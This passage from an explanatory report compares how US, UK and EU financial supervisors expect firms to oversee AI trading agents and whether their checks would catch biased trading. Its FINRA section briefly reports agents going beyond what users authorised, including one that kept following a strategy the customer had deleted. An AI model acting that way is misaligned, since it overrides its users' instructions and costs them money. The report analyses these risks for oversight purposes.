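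House Democrats asked for firmer answers a month after Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents. Their letter to Atkins, which the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) published, is dated 23 June and contains 13 questions. Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) names eight members as signatories. Their main questions were:

- Did the SEC approve agentic trading, or give any broker or developer formal guidance, before it started?
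- Does a customer's choice of an outside agent reduce the broker's obligations?
- When must an agent's developer register as a broker or adviser, and must the agent act in the user's best interest?
- Could agents trained on similar data trade in the same direction and make markets more volatile?
- Does the SEC have enough legal authority, or does Congress need to act?

The members also asked whether the SEC required funding limits, order-size limits, approval procedures or transaction logs. Robinhood already offers several of these controls. The members urged the SEC to revisit the issues raised by the 2023 proposal.

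They asked for a reply by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a blog post by elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public response by 13 August. The letter came from members of the minority party, who had no power to compel an answer, so the lack of a public response isn't very revealing. The post argues that Atkins's principle works when a broker builds and supplies the agent, but not when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects them. In that case, it is unclear which firm has deployed the tool.

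The principle may not settle even the easier case of built-in agents, since Robinhood supplies them and still says that hosting them isn't advice. In late September, Roberts described liability as unresolved.

Individual customers' claims may not settle the question either, because Robinhood's terms for Cortex and for the test version of its agent both send disputes to arbitration. An arbitrator can compensate a customer for an agent's losses, but the award doesn't bind later arbitrators or set a precedent for courts.

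## What do financial supervisors expect of firms?

A financial supervisor can inspect a broker's systems before any customer has lost money, which a court or an arbitrator can't do. Supervisors in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all hold firms responsible for the AI they use. Most of the checks they ask for would catch an agent that ignores its instructions or gets its facts wrong. But they could miss an agent that does neither and still trades too often, sells winning investments too early or raises its stakes after a loss.

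### FINRA's guidance on agents

In December 2025, FINRA (2025) gave generative AI its own chapter in its 2026 oversight report, an annual guide to what its staff have seen at American brokers. This was the first edition to discuss the risks of agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Four of the listed risks matter most for trading:

- An agent may go beyond what the user authorised or intended. A customer might ask for higher returns, for example, and get a portfolio bought with borrowed money.
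- Its decisions may be hard to trace if it reasons through many steps. One agent in Barton and colleagues' futures fleet kept following a strategy that the customer had deleted, so the current instructions could not explain its trades.
- A general-purpose agent may lack specialist knowledge. Agents in the same fleet borrowed as heavily to trade volatile assets as calm ones.
- A badly designed goal may lead an agent to make choices that harm investors. In Lee and colleagues' gambling experiments, models went bankrupt almost twice as often when they had to set themselves a profit target.

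FINRA suggests that firms test a model's privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. Once the model is in use, firms might store its prompts and outputs, record which version they used and when, and have people review the outputs, with regular checks for errors or bias. FINRA also suggests that firms using agents consider where to involve a person and how to track and limit what the agents do.

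FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements and that firms need not adopt any practice beyond what existing rules require. Those rules require a broker to have a reasonably designed supervisory system, whatever technology the broker uses. A broker with no record of why its agents traded would probably struggle to show that it had such a system.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), Ruppert, who runs FINRA's regulatory operations, repeated the list of risks and added that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than normal supervision assumes. Ruppert also asked firms to report their experience with agents, which will inform future guidance. FINRA's 2027 report had not appeared by early December 2026, but the previous one came out on 9 December, so it may appear within days.

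### Would these checks find a biased agent?

The records that FINRA suggests would be enough to test for all three mistakes. A typical prompt contains the agent's holdings, its cash and recent prices, and the output contains its order. The broker's account records would supply any missing purchase prices. A reliable comparison of PGR with PLR needs about 4,200 gains and losses. These could come from 2,100 accounts that each made one sale while holding two winners and two losers, though the broker should spread the sample over many days.

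But having the records doesn't mean anyone will do the calculation, and the other suggested checks are poor substitutes for it. Suppose an agent sells a share at $50 that it bought at $40, and tells a reviewer that it is locking in a profit. Nothing is wrong with that sale. The disposition effect shows up only across many sales, so a person who approves trades one at a time could approve every one and never see it.

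Accuracy tests have the same weakness. An agent that quotes the right price, calculates the gain correctly and describes the company fairly will pass, even if it then sells for a bad reason.

A check for "bias" might catch the problem, depending on how the firm interprets the word. FINRA defines bias as skewed or incorrect output that results from a model's design or from limited or inaccurate data. If a model learned from millions of investors' posts to sell winners, its data was not limited, and the posts may accurately describe what those investors did. The definition could still cover this tendency as a result of the model's design, but a compliance department will more likely look for outdated facts or unfair treatment of some customers.

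Recording the model version lets a broker compare PGR and PLR before and after an upgrade. This matters because models respond differently to the same prompt, so an upgrade could change how readily thousands of accounts sell winners, even if the broker's own software stays the same.

Limits can contain a mistake without revealing it to the broker. If an agent starts with a $250 stake and doubles it after each loss, a $1,000 per-trade cap blocks the fourth trade, which would have been $2,000. The broker would learn about the doubling only if someone asked why the agent kept hitting its limit. The cap also doesn't prevent overtrading in small amounts.

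### The Mills Review and the British problem of inertia

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. Its board asked executive director Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), ranks uses of AI by how much the human still does. At one end, a person uses AI as a tool. Further along, the person approves actions the AI has prepared, and at the far end the person only observes while the AI acts within agreed limits. Mills cites Robinhood's opening to outside agents as an early example. A customer who turns off approvals for one of Robinhood's built-in agents has moved from approving its actions to observing them.

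For the review, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 British adults about delegating financial decisions. If such a tool were available, 36 per cent said they would use AI that made recommendations, 30 per cent would use AI that asked permission before each action, and 20 per cent would use AI that acted alone on preset goals. People often don't do what they say they would in surveys about hypothetical products, so the 20 per cent figure reflects curiosity more than likely use.

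The survey also suggests that customers may be a weak safeguard. About 26 per cent of respondents belonged to groups that Mills classed as less aware of AI's limitations, and these groups included both confident and unconfident users. Mills describes people who rely on AI uncritically as more open to autonomous financial services and less aware of the risks. If so, the customers most likely to let an agent trade without their approval are among the least likely to notice a bad pattern in its trades.

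Mills worries mainly about people who do too little with their money. Only 9 per cent of British consumers use traditional financial advice. Among people with at least £10,000 to invest, 61 per cent keep at least three-quarters of it in cash. Mills hopes agents will help people who lack time or confidence "act more often, review decisions more regularly".

Acting more often probably helps customers with savings accounts and insurance. Someone who moves £10,000 from an account paying 1 per cent to one paying 4 per cent gains £300 a year from a single switch. But trading shares more often cost Barber and Odean's households money. A supervisor who counts activity as a sign that agents are helping would therefore rate an overtrading agent well. The same agent could help a customer by moving idle cash into a sensible fund, and then trade that fund every morning for no benefit.

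### Who protects the customer from the agent?

Mills warns about a personalised form of *deceptive design*, in which a firm's software learns which prompts and obstacles work best on each customer and adapts them in real time. An AI interface could look like neutral help while the firm optimises it for revenue. Customers who only approve or observe the AI's actions are less likely to notice this, because they see less of what happens.

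Mills suggests that an independent agent, such as one the customer built, could filter out manipulative prompts and counteract the customer's behavioural biases. It could plausibly do the first, since it has no reason to favour the broker's products. But independence from the broker doesn't remove the model's existing biases. GPT-4o readily sold winners in Hashimoto and colleagues' test, where no broker was involved, and customers can write their own biases into an agent's instructions. Independent agents are also the hardest for supervisors to monitor, since there may be no regulated firm responsible for their decisions.

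That gap exists partly because regulation covers only certain activities. British firms need authorisation for activities such as advising on investments, and the boundary around these regulated activities is called the *perimeter*. Mills found that general-purpose AI tools could influence financial decisions from outside the perimeter without clear oversight. In the survey, about 26 per cent of people trusted such tools for financial advice, and only around two in five could identify what protection they would have.

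When something goes wrong, Mills expects firms to have auditable records, clear routes for complaints, and enough understanding of the AI's output to explain it. But customers must recognise a problem before they can complain. They are more likely to notice an order they never wanted than the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments and hold losing ones, because the sales look like a series of profits.

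Mills concluded that the overall regulatory framework is sound, and the firms and groups that responded mostly wanted clarity about the existing rules. Of the seven recommendations, five bear on trading agents:

- Secure the perimeter and adapt it to AI.
- Coordinate oversight across the whole financial system.
- Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules to it.
- Lay the foundations for agents that act for consumers, including trusted ways for them to identify themselves and connect.
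- Give the FCA its own AI tools for supervision.

The other two are to expand the FCA's AI Lab, which supports firms' experiments, and to develop a public-interest AI service that improves people's financial skills.

The supervisory tools could matter most for shared biases. Mills notes that firms relying on similar models and data could produce correlated behaviour and herding that no single firm can see. When the token fleet's agents rushed into FEET, one company could see all their trades because it ran all the accounts. If ten brokers' agents ran on the same model, each broker would see only its own agents' trades. A supervisor could combine the data from all ten and calculate PGR and PLR for each model across firms, provided it collected holdings and purchase prices as well as trades.

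### What the FCA has done since July

In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with firms and its AI Lab. The examples are meant to help firms apply the existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also warned firms against relying too heavily on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. That warning would apply to a broker whose agents all run on another company's model, which the broker can't inspect or retrain.

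On 24 November the FCA went further with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Some products may need authorisation when they launch, and others may come to need it as their makers add features.

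The FCA has given AI developers a clearer warning than the SEC has. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that a company could fall within British financial regulation if its general assistant gains the ability to invest for users. For example, a developer could need authorisation if it connects a chatbot that previously only discussed shares to a brokerage account.

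Firms that are already authorised can't pass their obligations to the software, and the business and its senior managers remain responsible, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). O'Hanlon (2026) reported on 30 November, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers.

The perimeter review is the main work still unfinished. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* places it three to six months after the Mills Review, a window that ends in early January 2027. The November guidance covers agents that take actions. A chatbot that tells millions of people what to buy but never acts on their accounts is probably the harder case for the perimeter.

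### How the Consumer Duty treats a biased agent

Much of the British approach rests on the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023. A firm must act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The Duty covers brokers that only carry out orders as well as those that advise. It therefore applies to a British broker whether or not its agent makes a recommendation, whereas much depends on that question under Regulation Best Interest.

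Harm is foreseeable if the firm knew about it or could reasonably have been expected to know. Under the Duty, a firm need not prevent a loss from a risk that the customer understood and accepted. For the agent that buys and sells a tenth of its account every day, a 15 per cent fall in its shares with the market is an ordinary investment loss. But its trading costs of 5 per cent a year are foreseeable, because the broker can calculate them in advance from the agent's schedule and the cost of a trade.

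The disposition effect is harder to call foreseeable, since researchers haven't established whether current models have it. But a broker whose own records showed a large gap between PGR and PLR could no longer argue that it was unforeseeable, which gives firms an incentive not to measure the gap. The rules limit this incentive by requiring firms to monitor customers' outcomes and boards to assess them at least once a year, but a firm could monitor returns and complaints without ever calculating PGR.

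Under the Duty, the FCA's rules also give an example of bad faith that involves behavioural biases: exploiting them to mislead customers or create demand for a product. If an app detected that a customer had lost £200 and suggested a cheap option that could win it all back, it would be exploiting the break-even effect, and the firm would find that very hard to defend.

If the agent itself tries to win back the £200, the bias is the agent's, so nobody has exploited a bias of the customer's. The rule on foreseeable harm fits that case better. In a third case, the customer has written "always win back losses" into the instructions. The firm probably doesn't have to overrule that instruction, but accepting it without a warning would hardly support the customer's objectives.

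### The European Union's test for switching

In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national markets regulators, issued a statement on AI in retail investment services. ESMA holds management responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools made them, and expects managers to understand how their firm uses AI. It also expects firms to test algorithms and their results under varied market conditions, tell clients about the AI, and keep records. The statement also covers staff who consult a public chatbot without their managers' knowledge.

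ESMA applied the EU's existing rules on *suitability* to AI. A firm that gives personal investment advice or manages a client's portfolio must make sure its choices fit the client's objectives, finances, knowledge and risk tolerance. Using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility.

Those rules contain the closest thing to a test for overtrading in any of the three systems. When advice or portfolio management involves switching investments, the firm must compare the costs and benefits and be able to show that the benefits are greater. Wang's agents would have failed this test on average, since their swaps gained less over 20 trading days than they cost.

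However, a firm has to make the comparison before the switch, so the benefit is a forecast. If a switch costs 0.2 per cent and the agent predicts a gain of 1 per cent, the switch passes. An overconfident agent can make the same prediction every day, pass every time and still spend 5 per cent of the account in a year. To detect this, the firm would have to compare the agent's past forecasts with the actual results.

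The suitability rules also don't apply to every agent. If a Scalable Capital customer connects their own AI assistant and it sends orders, the broker may only be carrying them out. A firm that supplied an agent and let it choose trades without approval would look much more like a portfolio manager.

### Expectations against tests

The table compares these rules and guidance with the tests for the three mistakes. "Required" means that a firm must do the test or something close to it. "Implied" means that a general duty would be hard to meet without the test, and "absent" means that a firm could comply fully without ever doing it. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that SEC examiners plan new reviews of how brokers follow Regulation Best Interest, so the row for that rule matters more than usual in the coming year.

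| Rules or guidance | When they apply | Turnover and return after costs | PGR and PLR | Position size after gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's guidance on agents | Brokers that use AI; not binding | Absent | Absent, though the suggested logs would allow it | Absent, though FINRA suggests limits on agents' actions |
| Regulation Best Interest (US) | The broker recommends the trades | Implied: a recommended series must not be excessive | Absent | Implied: the risk must suit the customer |
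| Consumer Duty (UK) | Authorised firms, with or without advice | Implied: trading costs are a foreseeable harm | Absent until the firm has reason to suspect a bias | Implied if the firm lets agents raise their own stakes |
| Suitability rules (EU) | The firm advises or manages the portfolio | Required in part: the expected benefit of each switch must exceed its cost | Absent | Implied: the risk must suit the client |
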